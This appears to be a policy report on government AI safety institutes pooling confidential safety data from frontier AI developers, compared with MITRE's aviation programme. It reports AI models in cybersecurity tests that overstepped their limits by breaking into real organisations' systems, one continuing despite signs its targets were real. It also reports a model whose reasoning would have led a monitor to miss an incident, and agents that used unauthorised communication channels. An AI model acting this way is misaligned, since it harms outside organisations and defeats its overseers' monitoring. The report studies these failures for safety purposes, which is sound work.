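# Government AI safety institutes as trusted intermediaries for pooled safety data

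## Why would rival AI developers need an intermediary to share safety data?

A trusted intermediary is a body that receives confidential data from competing companies, keeps each company's data from the others and returns only combined findings. US aviation relies on MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, to do this. Airlines send MITRE their safety records through a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). MITRE removes whatever identifies an airline, analyses the records together and shares the lessons with all participants.

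Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have comparable records: incidents, near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), test results, vulnerabilities and failed safeguards. Each company mostly keeps this safety data to itself. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and its counterpart in the US Commerce Department, already deal with several of these companies and might be able to pool their data as MITRE does for airlines. Whether they could depends first on what the companies would gain from pooling and why they do not share the data directly with each other.

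### A fault that several developers shared

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, a rival, responded by searching its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had reached the open internet and broken into an outside organisation's real systems. Three organisations were affected. The models were attempting "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment,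 had left the connection open.

The test's isolation had failed, and Irregular also tested other developers' models, so Anthropic's rivals probably needed to know about the failure. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. On 30 July it published an account in which it urged other developers to carry out similar reviews. The account does not mention contacting any of them directly.

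The rivals had the same problem. On 5 August, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving one of Meta's models access to the internet, where the model hacked another organisation, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. On 18 September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during tests in May. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported that Irregular confirmed the same security issues were behind the Google case and the others, and said it had notified the relevant developers in late July.

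Word did spread fairly quickly once somebody started looking, but this depended on luck. OpenAI's public admission prompted Anthropic's search, although the two faults differed (OpenAI's models exploited an unknown vulnerability, while Claude used access that had been left open). Irregular could warn its other customers because it knew who they were. If five developers had each built their own filter against dangerous requests, and one trick defeated all five, there would have been no shared supplier to warn them. Whoever found the trick would have had to publish it, which would also inform attackers, or contact competitors one at a time.

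### What pooling would add

Serious failures are rare in any one company's records. Anthropic's six runs were about one in 23,500 of those it first reviewed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later, far wider search of about 481 million transcripts found one more incident, bringing the total to four. That incident dated from January, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

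Pooling test records makes rare failures easier to detect. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 test runs and five developers each carry out 50,000 runs, each developer should expect 0.5 failures. Assuming the failures are independent, a given developer has about a 39% chance (1 − e^(−0.5)) of seeing at least one, and only about a 9% chance of seeing two or more, which is when people start to suspect a pattern. Across the combined records, the expected number rises to 2.5, and the chances rise to about 92% for at least one failure and 71% for two or more. These figures are illustrative, and real failures cluster. Four of Anthropic's six runs, for example, hit the same organisation. Clustering makes the gain from pooling smaller than the formula suggests, but some gain remains.

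Pooled records would also allow comparisons that no single developer can make. Anthropic's three models behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, continued the attack. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped. Anthropic said this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three uncontrolled incidents were not enough to be confident. Google says that Gemini also stopped. Someone with transcripts from every developer could properly examine whether more advanced models behave better.

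Sharing safety data could also keep developers from repeating each other's mistakes. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, makes this case for direct exchanges between developers in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). He argues that sharing incidents and near misses speeds up learning and prevents repeated mistakes, but he does not measure the effect. The Irregular incidents are a partial test, and the result is mixed. Google's incidents were already two months old when Anthropic published, so even an instant warning in late July would have prevented none of them. A warning in January, after the first known case, might have prevented all of them, but nobody had noticed that case. A pool limited to what developers had already spotted would not have included it, so the value of a pool depends heavily on whether contributors search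 their records or let somebody else do it.

### Why developers hold back

An incident report detailed enough to be useful may also show competitors what an unreleased model can do, how its developer tests it and which safeguards were running at the time. When Anthropic brought in METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate the incidents, it first signed an agreement permitting its employees to share confidential information, as Anthropic explained in September. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulatory scrutiny may be the reason, though commercial secrecy would explain it just as well.

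Bad publicity is a second deterrent. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not detected the intrusions, so Anthropic might have got away with keeping quiet. But silence can also bring bad publicity. TechSpot reported in the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* that Google "kept it quiet for months". That is right counting from the tests in May, but the delay was only seven or eight weeks if Google first learned of the incidents from Irregular's notice in late July. A private channel would let a developer warn its peers without deciding on the same day whether to go public.

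Developers also have to consider who else might read the report. Anthropic reported that its models extracted credentials, accessed a database with several hundred rows of production data, and published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It also wrote that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the tests live would have helped it find the problem sooner. Engineers are deliberately candid in such reports, and Anthropic cites the custom of the "blameless postmortem", a review that looks for causes rather than culprits. Regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers don't have to follow that custom, and an admission that the company could have prevented the harm would support a negligence claim.

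The reason developers usually give is antitrust liability. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes a researcher who finds a risk that also affects another company's models and wants to contact a counterpart there. The law is too unclear for lawyers at the researcher's company to give general permission, so they have to analyse the facts of each case, which takes time. An opinion from the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission often takes months. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members exchange safety information, yet its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust law had made them cautious about even discussing how to detect distillation (copying a model by training another on its outputs).

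Legal risk probably explains less of the reluctance than the companies say. Blaming the law is more comfortable than blaming one's own rivalries, and the Just Security article comes from people who had input into a bill to relax the rules. They concede that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also play a part. But Felstead reasonably argues that the fear need not be well founded to have an effect, because a cautious company will avoid even an exchange that a court would allow.

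Sharing safety data directly can raise concerns under competition law. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and rivals can use an exchange of information to reach such an agreement or to make one unnecessary. For example, companies that know each other's prices, costs or launch dates can compete less hard without agreeing to. Safety data can include this kind of information. If one developer learns that a competitor's new model has failed an important test, it can guess that the launch will be delayed and take longer over its own. A third party that returns only combined findings may ease the concern, because each developer then learns that a type of safeguard fails, and how to repair it, without learning whose launch is late. But competitors can also coordinate through a third party, in what lawyers call a hub-and-spoke arrangement, so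 using an intermediary does not by itself make an exchange lawful.

### What the intermediary would do

The intermediary receives safety data from developers in confidence. It de-identifies the data by removing details that show which company, model or person a record came from, and it returns lessons to the developers. Often it will also aggregate records from several contributors so that it releases only totals, rates or trends.

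In the summer of 2026 such a body would have compared transcripts from Anthropic, Meta and Google to find what they had in common. One common element was live internet access in tests that were supposed to have none. Another was a fictional target company with the same name as a real internet domain, which Irregular put down to human error, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). The intermediary could then have sent every developer a short notice advising them to check all routes out of their test environments, not to rely on telling the model that it is offline, and to make sure that invented company names are not in use. The notice need not have named any developer. Whether to name Irregular would have been a harder decision, because the warning would have been much less useful without the name, but the name would have strongly hinted at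 the sources to anyone who knew Irregular's customers.

An intermediary works with data that developers already hold, whereas a tester produces new results about a model. One body can do both, but the roles may conflict. The UK institute reported an incident of its own from its testing of Claude Mythos 5, so as an intermediary it would have held a record about itself. The job also differs from regulation, because a regulator can order changes or impose penalties, and companies tend to be less frank with anyone who can punish them. An intermediary would not publish named incident reports like those Anthropic released in July, which let the public hold a company to account. A confidential pool cannot do that, and a developer that contributes to one still has to tell the organisations it has harmed.

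### The two institutes

The British government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It grew out of an existing taskforce on frontier AI and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute to signal a focus on crime and national security.

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in the same month of 2023 and placed it in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports. This report uses "the US center" for the organization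 under all three names.

### Five tests for an intermediary

Developers will share safety data only if the intermediary addresses their reasons for withholding it, and the pooled data must produce the expected benefits to justify the effort. These requirements give five tests for the two institutes and any alternative to them.

1. Independence. Neither the contributing companies nor other parts of government should be able to steer the findings or put the data to another use.
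2. Legal protection of the data. The law has to keep the records from competitors, journalists, plaintiffs and enforcement agencies, and the protection has to hold when somebody goes to court to get them. A promise of discretion is not enough.
3. Technical ability. Staff must be able to recognise that two very different transcripts show the same fault, and they need the means to search at scale. Anthropic alone had 481 million transcripts to go through.
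4. Enough contributors. If only two or three companies take part, rare events remain hard to see, and each participant can work out which of the others a record came from.
5. Lessons that reach those who can act. In the Irregular case that meant a testing company as well as the developers, so a notice that went only to the contributors would have missed the firm that had to repair the test environment.

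## How does MITRE's aviation programme work, and why do airlines trust it?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation and runs its air traffic control, launched ASIAS with the airline industry in October 2007. Fatal crashes had become so rare by then that safety staff could no longer learn enough from investigating them. To find hazards before they killed anyone, they needed to study ordinary flights, and far more of them than any one airline operates.

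Accounts differ on how many airlines joined at the start. MITRE's *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* gives four, the programme's own history on the ASIAS website gives seven, and an audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, *FAA’s Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), gives eleven. Membership then grew to 44 airlines in 2013, by the audit's count, and 46 at the fifteenth anniversary, by MITRE's. Those 46 flew more than 99% of US airline operations. Counting business jet operators, flight schools and helicopter operators, over 220 operators have now joined.

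### One record's route through ASIAS

The confidential records come mainly from two voluntary programmes. In Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), an airline routinely downloads flight data from its aircraft and looks for trends. In the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), pilots and other employees report hazards and their own mistakes, with protection against legal or disciplinary reprisals. By January 2013, ASIAS had access to more than 136,000 ASAP reports and FOQA data from over 9 million flights.

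Suppose a jet is descending over hills in Northern California when its terrain warning system sounds, although the crew can see they are in no danger. The aircraft's recorder logs the alert, and the captain files an ASAP report after landing. The airline deletes its own name and the crew's names from both records, then sends the records to MITRE under a signed memorandum that governs how MITRE stores, uses and releases the data.

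MITRE's analysts check the data and translate the reports into a common vocabulary, because airlines file the same kind of event under different headings. Software extracts details such as the location, which pilots may mention only partway through a written account. The analysts then combine the airlines' records with radar tracks, weather data and air traffic procedures (they call this "fusion"). The flight recorder shows what the aircraft did, the captain's report explains how the crew understood it, and radar shows what else was nearby.

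ASIAS members did not agree to fuse their data flight by flight until 2015, eight years after the launch. They may have hesitated because matching a record to a particular flight on radar can reveal which airline flew it. MITRE probably has to know which records belong to which airline anyway, because its online portal lets each airline view its own data beside the industry's. The airlines therefore rely on MITRE to keep them anonymous to each other and to the FAA.

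The portal is also the quickest way for airlines to learn from the pooled data. Since 2010 it has offered benchmarks that let an airline compare its rate of an event with the combined rate for other airlines. The safety manager at our imaginary airline could find out that its crews receive terrain warnings at twice the combined rate, without learning any competitor's figure.

A problem that looks widespread may prompt a directed study. *Peripheral Vision* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports that a working group from government and industry then sees more of the raw data than the portal shows. The results go to members and to bodies such as the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a partnership of government and industry founded in 1997. CAST can turn them into "safety enhancements", changes that airlines, manufacturers and the FAA adopt voluntarily. The FAA can also issue a public alert, which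 reaches operators that never joined ASIAS. It first issued one based on ASIAS data in 2014, warning operators about taking off with the wing flaps wrongly set.

Safety staff from rival airlines meet behind closed doors twice a year at a conference called InfoShare, where they present their problems and how they dealt with them. About 800 people from industry and government attended in 2015, and one business-aviation safety manager told Rosenkrans that InfoShare was probably the best part of membership. MITRE's analysts also use what they hear there to decide what to search for in the data.

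The terrain warnings in the example come from a real case. ASIAS's first study, which ended in 2008, began with reports that alerts in Northern California were increasingly false or overcautious. Pilots who hear too many false alarms may start to ignore genuine ones too. MITRE's analysts combined several kinds of data to identify what was setting off the alerts when aircraft were not at risk, then used the findings to locate other places in the country where such alerts were frequent. As a result, CAST adopted three safety enhancements in 2009.

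This is a good example of why pooling helps, because an airline looking only at its own flights could easily have mistaken the alerts for a local nuisance. It is weaker evidence that pooling saves lives, because MITRE gives no figures for how far the false alerts fell or how many crashes that prevented.

### Who decides what to study, and what the FAA sees

Other bodies choose the questions MITRE studies. The DOT Office of Inspector General described an Executive Board that approved every analysis and had members from the FAA, NASA, the airlines, the manufacturers and the unions. Since 2024 ASIAS has been part of a larger structure, the United States Aerospace Safety Team. Under the current procedure, according to ASIAS, a working group first evaluates a possible problem and passes its findings to the United States Safety Assurance Team, which decides whether to enter the problem in a national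 register and analyse it further.

Joint control reassures contributors that nobody will search their data without an agreed purpose. It also gives the organisations being studied some influence over which questions are asked. The auditors did not report that airlines had blocked a study, but joint control would make it easy to give an awkward one low priority. In a follow-up audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) found that the FAA still lacked a robust process for prioritising requests for analysis.

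FAA staff sit on these bodies and take part in studies, but the agency cannot see data from an identifiable operator. In 2013 only about 70 FAA accounts had access to the confidential part of ASIAS. Most belonged to CAST members, programme managers and the Executive Board. The inspectors who supervise individual airlines had no regular access even to national trends. They could see confidential data only if an airline chose to show them its own records, or if they joined an approved study under strict non-disclosure rules.

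The auditors surveyed inspectors and analysts, and of the 292 respondents who knew something about ASIAS, 216 (74%) said that seeing national trends would improve their oversight. An inspector who learned that a type of aircraft was having problems elsewhere could check for the same problems at the airline they supervised. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates crashes, made a similar point after a Colgan Air flight crashed in 2009. Colgan had no working FOQA programme, and the board thought the airline might have benefited from what other airlines knew about the same type of aircraft.

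The FAA promised to provide trends for its inspection staff by 2010 and later moved the date to December 2015. In 2021 the auditors found that inspectors still did not have them. A delayed computer system explains part of this, but FAA officials also said the data were never intended for supervising airlines, which is probably the main reason. National trends do not identify anybody, so keeping them from inspectors goes further than anonymity requires. The FAA seems to have accepted weaker oversight in return for data it would not otherwise get.

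### What the trust rests on

Airlines worried that safety data they gave the government could become public, and separately that it could lead to punishment. Before ASIAS, airlines in the FOQA programme let FAA staff inspect their data on company premises but would not let them take any away. The preamble to the FAA's rule *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001) attributes this to the Freedom of Information Act. Anyone can use the Act to request a record that a federal agency holds, and airlines feared that the public would misinterpret the data.

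ASIAS avoids much of this problem by keeping the data outside the government. Airlines sign their agreements with MITRE, which stores the records. Jeff Mittelman, a MITRE engineer on the programme, told Rosenkrans that information requests do not arise because the FAA does not have the data. Each airline still owns the data it submits, and no other participant can look at it directly.

MITRE suits this role partly because of its legal form. The part of MITRE that handles ASIAS is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a privately run body that works for the government. General federal rules limit an FFRDC's conflicts of interest, require it to be objective and independent, and bar it from competing with ordinary companies for government contracts. In exchange, it gets unusual access to sensitive government and commercial data. MITRE also runs no airline and builds no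 aircraft, so it has little to gain from using one contributor's secrets or passing them to another.

FFRDC status does not make MITRE independent of the regulator, though. The FAA sponsors the centre, selected MITRE to run ASIAS and pays for the programme. An airline might reasonably worry that the FAA would press MITRE to reveal a name. To get one, the FAA would have to break or renegotiate the agreements, and the airlines and unions on the governing bodies would see it do so. MITRE says its decades of work for the FAA were not enough to earn its partners' trust, and that it also had to show them it could protect the data, keep the data anonymous and find something useful in it.

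FAA funding also lets members join for free, which matters most to small operators. A business-jet department that makes 1,000 flights a year is busy for its sector, but it has too few flights for good statistics and can rarely afford its own analysts.

The programme's first guiding principle addresses the fear of punishment by limiting the use of ASIAS information to system-wide safety issues and ruling out punitive use. The members' agreements also exclude commercial, competitive and litigation purposes. NBAA's *Sharing Aviation Safety Data Is a Good Thing* (2017) reports that in ten years there had been no known security breach and no enforcement case arising from the data, and that no airline had left over security or privacy. NBAA, the business-aviation trade association, was recruiting for ASIAS at the time, so it was hardly neutral. The airlines' own conduct is better evidence, because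 they can leave at any time and ASIAS's coverage of airline operations still rose from 95% in 2013 to 99% in 2020.

Unions also have seats on the governing bodies. Most ASAP reports come from pilots or mechanics admitting to a mistake. If employees thought the data could get them fired, they would write fewer reports, and their employers' trust in MITRE would not help much.

### The statutes behind the promises

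Congress began to protect voluntary safety data in 1996, eleven years before ASIAS existed. Section 40123 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Protection of voluntarily submitted information*, forbids the FAA to disclose safety or security information that was provided voluntarily. It overrides other laws and binds any agency to which the FAA passes the information. But it applies only if the head of the FAA finds that disclosure would discourage people from providing that type of information, that the information helps the FAA do its job, and that secrecy is consistent with the agency's safety and security duties.

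The FAA put this into practice in 2001 with a regulation, Part 193. It received some 34 comments on the rule from airlines, unions, newspapers and press-freedom groups. Some critics argued that industry would use the rule to hide safety problems, and that the FAA should make reporting compulsory instead. The FAA replied that the public was not receiving this information anyway, and that a company legally required to report "tends to report exactly what is required and nothing more". That seems right for near misses, because outsiders often cannot detect them and so cannot punish anyone for failing to report them. It is less convincing for flight-recorder data, because an inspector could at least check whether a company had handed over the files.

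Part 193 protects airlines from public disclosure much more than from the regulator. The FAA said that it expected to use protected information to identify the need for new rules, investigations or inspections. The regulation does not set each programme's enforcement policy, although the order that protects the information must state when enforcement might lead to disclosure. The promise not to punish airlines on the basis of ASIAS data therefore comes from the programme's own agreements, and it is reinforced by the fact that the FAA cannot see which airline supplied the data.

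A second statute, enacted in 2012 and found in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 44735*, bars the FAA from releasing ASAP reports, FOQA data and similar voluntary records, including ASIAS studies, in response to public requests. Unlike section 40123, it does not depend on findings by the head of the FAA. In 2024 Congress extended the bar to other federal agencies that receive the records from the FAA. In the same act, Congress required the FAA to review and update Part 193 within 180 days, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *49 U.S.C. · Chapter 401*.

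The 2012 statute does not cover information stripped of everything likely to identify its source. ASIAS works with this kind of information, so thoroughly anonymising a record can remove the statute's protection. Congress may have thought that anonymous data could not embarrass anyone, but airlines had told the FAA before 2001 that the public could misread even de-identified data. Section 40123 might protect this information, but only if the FAA made the necessary findings.

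The gap matters little while MITRE holds the records, since the statute restricts what the government may release. MITRE wrote at the fifteenth anniversary that the FAA planned to modernise and "migrate" the system, with a new role for MITRE. If that ever put the airlines' data on FAA computers, the gap would matter more, because the airlines would depend on the statutes for protection they now get from MITRE's custody. Neither statute stops a plaintiff from asking a court for an airline's own copy of a report, and courts have disagreed about such requests.

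The first statute came in 1996, the regulation in 2001, ASIAS in 2007 and the fusion of data on individual flights in 2015. Mwendwa (2021), a MITRE analyst, writes in *Achieving Global Safety Data Aggregation and Processing* that the trust in US aviation took decades to build. A new intermediary could copy the agreements in a few months, but it would have no record of keeping them.

### NASA's system for individuals

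Pilots, controllers and mechanics can also report hazards without going through their employers, by using the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names and adds many of the reports to a public database. The FAA's rules forbid it to use these reports in enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. NASA was a sensible choice to receive the reports because it knows about aviation but does not license pilots or fine airlines.

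NASA's system has no flight-recorder data from the airlines and offers them no benchmarks. It relies on voluntary reports, so it can show that a hazard exists but not reliably how common it is. ASIAS uses the NASA reports as one of its many datasets. The two systems complement each other, and a report to NASA can reveal something that an airline would prefer not to share.

### Has it made flying safer?

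Supporters of aviation's approach often quote an 83% fall in the risk of dying on a US commercial flight, but almost none of it can be due to ASIAS. Mwendwa dates the fall to the years from 1998 to 2008 and credits CAST, better aircraft, better traffic management and regulation. According to ASIAS's own timeline, CAST was already reporting an 83% reduction in the fatal accident rate when ASIAS received its charter in autumn 2007. CAST adopted the first safety measures based on ASIAS data in 2009.

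The fall is still some evidence that government and industry can improve safety together without compulsion, because CAST studied the causes of past crashes and persuaded companies to fix them voluntarily. The evidence is imperfect, since technology and regulation changed at the same time.

ASIAS's own effect on safety is harder to measure. Between 2007 and 2013 CAST identified 76 safety enhancements, but only five of those it had implemented resulted from confidential ASIAS data. By 2017 the number it had adopted on the basis of ASIAS data had risen to 22, according to NBAA. These figures count recommendations, not accidents avoided. Comparing members with non-members would not help either, because nearly every airline has joined. Fatal crashes are also now so rare that a single one can transform a year's statistics.

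Audits of the programme are less favourable than its own publicity. In 2013 the DOT Office of Inspector General found significant progress but also large gaps in the data. ASIAS had flight-recorder data for only about 41% of airline operations. It had none for some types of aircraft that made between 100,000 and 360,000 flights a year. One airline captured only 60% to 75% of its monthly data because it lacked maintenance staff to download the rest. MITRE could detect such problems but could only ask the airline to fix them.

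The FAA also wanted ASIAS to predict risks before they caused incidents. Its 2013 plan for this ran to 2018, but by 2021 it did not expect the full capability until 2025. ASIAS did find some hazards in advance. In 2014 CAST adopted its first measures based entirely on ASIAS data, with no accident or incident to prompt them. They dealt with aircraft straying from their assigned departure routes. But ASIAS lists no study of the Boeing 737 MAX until 2019, after the first of that aircraft's two fatal crashes, both outside the United States. Mwendwa points out that each airline and country had seen only a few flights of the new model, and that states and airlines are reluctant to share such data.

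### The warnings before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet landing at Washington's Reagan National Airport collided over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on board. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, was a member of ASIAS. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists several causes, beginning with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach. The contributing factors it lists include the absence of effective data sharing and analysis among the FAA, aircraft operators and others.

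That is a serious finding for a country with the world's best-known programme for sharing aviation data. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chairwoman Homendy (2026) told Congress what data had existed and who had used them. ASIAS held some of the warnings and had access to others.

| Evidence of close encounters near the airport | What it showed | ASIAS's position |
|---|---|---|
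| Pilots' ASAP reports | 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes, February 2020 to October 2024 | In the ASAP reports that ASIAS searched |
| Collision-avoidance alerts picked up by ground receivers | About 15 a month within 10 nautical miles, April 2023 to March 2025 | Available, but not actively monitored |
| ARIA, an FAA system that flags risky air traffic | About 390 encounters a month within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, October 2021 to December 2024 | Available, but not actively monitored |
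| PDARS, an FAA system based on radar | 348 encounters within 500 feet on two helicopter routes, January 2018 to February 2025 | A separate FAA system, which the FAA had not used to track such encounters |

The 85 reports come to about 18 a year, too few to stand out among hundreds of thousands unless somebody had counted close calls airport by airport. ASIAS analysts knew how to study this kind of hazard, but nobody had them do it thoroughly enough at Washington. The ASIAS portal already had airport-level tools in 2015, when a member described using them to assess the risk of aircraft overrunning the runways at Chicago Midway. ASIAS had also supported a team that studied the risk of midair collisions at Denver, where the FAA adopted an angled approach in 2022 to keep aircraft landing on parallel runways further apart.

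The people who could have acted also saw different parts of the evidence. PSA reviewed its pilots' reports and some collision-avoidance data from ASIAS, but it had no access to ARIA or PDARS. The Army did not participate in ASIAS and did not ask the FAA for data. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft were setting off collision alerts in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out. An industry-wide average would not have shown that operator that its own helicopters were involved.

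The FAA had the broadest access to safety data, and so the least excuse for missing the danger. Its air traffic organisation could use ASIAS, ARIA, PDARS and several reporting systems. ARIA flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. The reviewers assessed each event separately and mostly asked whether anyone had broken a rule. Jana Price, who led the NTSB's work on safety data, told the board that "the pattern was missed", as the Washington Examiner's *NTSB* (2026) reported.

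Better analysis might not have prevented the 2025 collision. After a near collision in 2013, a group that included controllers at the airport proposed moving or removing the stretch of helicopter route where the 2025 collision later happened. The group also asked the FAA to mark dangerous spots on pilots' charts. The FAA did neither. At least some people had identified the hazard without ASIAS, but they could not get the FAA to change the route, and MITRE could not have changed it either.

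The collision also exposed a problem with the data. ASIAS gave investigators early estimates of close encounters that conflicted with later ones, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026). There was no standard definition of a close encounter. The NTSB has since asked the FAA to write one, to notify everyone involved in a near collision while the data are still fresh, and to publish a database of close encounters and their locations. Publication would depart from the confidential model, but it would be sensible. Radar records aircraft positions whether or not anybody volunteers a report, so publishing them should not make pilots less willing to admit their mistakes.

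## Can safety data from a handful of AI developers be made anonymous?

ASIAS includes dozens of airlines, so a combined figure reveals little about any one of them. A pool of frontier AI developers might have only five large contributors, and they watch each other closely. Even if a company's name is deleted from a record, its rivals may be able to work out where the record came from. How easily they could do so depends on what the record contains.

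### Six kinds of safety data

| Kind of data | Use to rivals | How easily it reveals its source | Comparable across companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | High as a warning | Easily, because people outside the company know about them | Causes yes, counts no |
| Near misses | High, because there is still time to fix the fault | Less easily, because few outsiders know | Causes yes, counts no |
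| Evaluation scores | Mostly commercial | Easily, if the score is unusually good | Only if everyone runs the same test in the same way |
| Safeguard failures | High if rivals use similar safeguards | Depends on how unusual the safeguard is | Partly |
| Security vulnerabilities | High for shared software, low for in-house code | Hardly at all for shared software, easily for in-house code | Yes |
| Training observations | High for both safety and commerce | Easily, because they describe the company's methods | Rarely |

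Incidents and near misses can expose the same fault, but an incident has a victim. The developer has to contact the victim, and the victim may talk to the press. A near miss may leave no trace outside the developer's logs.

Both are hard to count. In July 2026 the UK institute ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models that it had deliberately given internet access. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs, and staff catalogued 19 such actions. The institute declared a single security incident and explained that most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent. A pool could record the episode as 1, 10 or 19. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune newsletter, made 19 its featured number, with the institute's caveat underneath.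 Counts also depend on how hard a developer looks. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, whereas a developer that searched none would report zero and look safer.

Causes are easier to compare, since Irregular could confirm that the same faults lay behind several developers' incidents.

Evaluation scores depend heavily on test conditions, so scores from different developers may not be comparable. NIST, the US center's parent agency, reports that the testing company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. A gap of that size between two developers' scores might therefore mean only that one of them had blocked the site. A record score on a hard test also points to the one or two companies that could have achieved it, and shows rivals how good an unreleased model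 is. Trends across many models reveal less, and the UK institute already publishes some without naming the models.

Some safeguard failures would be useful to everyone even if reported anonymously. Anthropic tested whether new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the event, would have caught its incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. A developer with a similar monitor could act on this without knowing whose monitor had failed. OpenAI, for instance, had announced in late August that it was putting far more computing power into monitoring its models' reasoning.

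Anyone who finds a vulnerability in common software can already report it directly to the maker, who can issue a fix without naming the finder. In July, OpenAI told the software company JFrog about a flaw that OpenAI's agents had exploited.

Training observations are the hardest to disguise. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents increasingly communicated through unauthorised channels during one training run. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of training its agents to work in teams. Rivals who train agents this way would benefit from the warning, but they would also learn something about OpenAI's methods, even if its name were removed.

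### What a total gives away

Suppose five developers report 20 incidents in a year and the intermediary publishes only the total. Developer A reported 6, so it knows the other four reported 14. If A and B share their counts, and B reported 5, they know the remaining three reported 9. Four developers acting together can work out the fifth's exact count.

Some totals reveal individual developers' counts even without collusion. If the total is zero, everyone knows that each developer reported zero incidents. If the total equals one developer's own count, that developer knows that its rivals reported none. Breaking the total down by category reveals more, because 20 incidents spread over five categories average only four each, and many categories will contain reports from only one or two companies. A change in membership can also reveal a developer's count. If a sixth developer joins and the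 total rises from 20 to 31, everyone can roughly estimate how many incidents the newcomer reported.

The UK exercise is a real example. OpenAI (2026) wrote that 2 of the 19 actions involved its own model and that the others came from "another lab". Because only two companies were involved, OpenAI could work out that the other had 17. Leaving out the other lab's name did little to hide its identity anyway, because OpenAI linked to the UK institute's account, which named Anthropic's Mythos 5.

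Public disclosures help rivals subtract known contributions from a pooled total. In September, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour that it had observed over the previous six months, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. If those six had been its whole contribution to a pool, anyone could have subtracted them from the total, leaving one fewer company that the remaining reports could have come from.

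Rivals would have reason to do this arithmetic. Plaintiffs have accused meat processors of identifying one another in supposedly anonymous reports from Agri Stats, a company that pooled their data.

### Adding random noise

Differential privacy is a more rigorous way to protect contributors. The publisher adds a random number to each figure before releasing it, so that nobody can be sure of the true figure. The more the publisher wants to hide, the larger these random numbers tend to be.

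Let D be the full set of records, and D′ the same set with one incident removed. A method M of producing a published figure is differentially private, with privacy setting ε (epsilon), if for every such pair and every set S of possible results

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S],

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. In other words, no result can be much likelier with the incident than without it. At ε = 0.5 the factor e^ε is about 1.65. A rival who began by thinking it 50% likely that the incident was in the data could not become more than about 62% sure from the published figure.

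For a count, the noise is usually drawn from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. Its scale must equal the largest change that the hidden records could make to the count, divided by ε. Hiding one incident at ε = 0.5 requires a scale of 1/0.5 = 2, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.8 (the scale times √2). The intermediary might publish 18 or 23 instead of 20, which is still useful.

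But a developer wants to hide its whole count, so that rivals can't tell whether it reported no incidents or six. The noise scale then has to be 6/0.5 = 12, with a standard deviation of about 17. If the true total were 20, the published figure would be wrong by more than 8 half the time and negative about one time in eleven. The cap of six also has to be fixed in advance, so if a developer had nine incidents, three would be left out.

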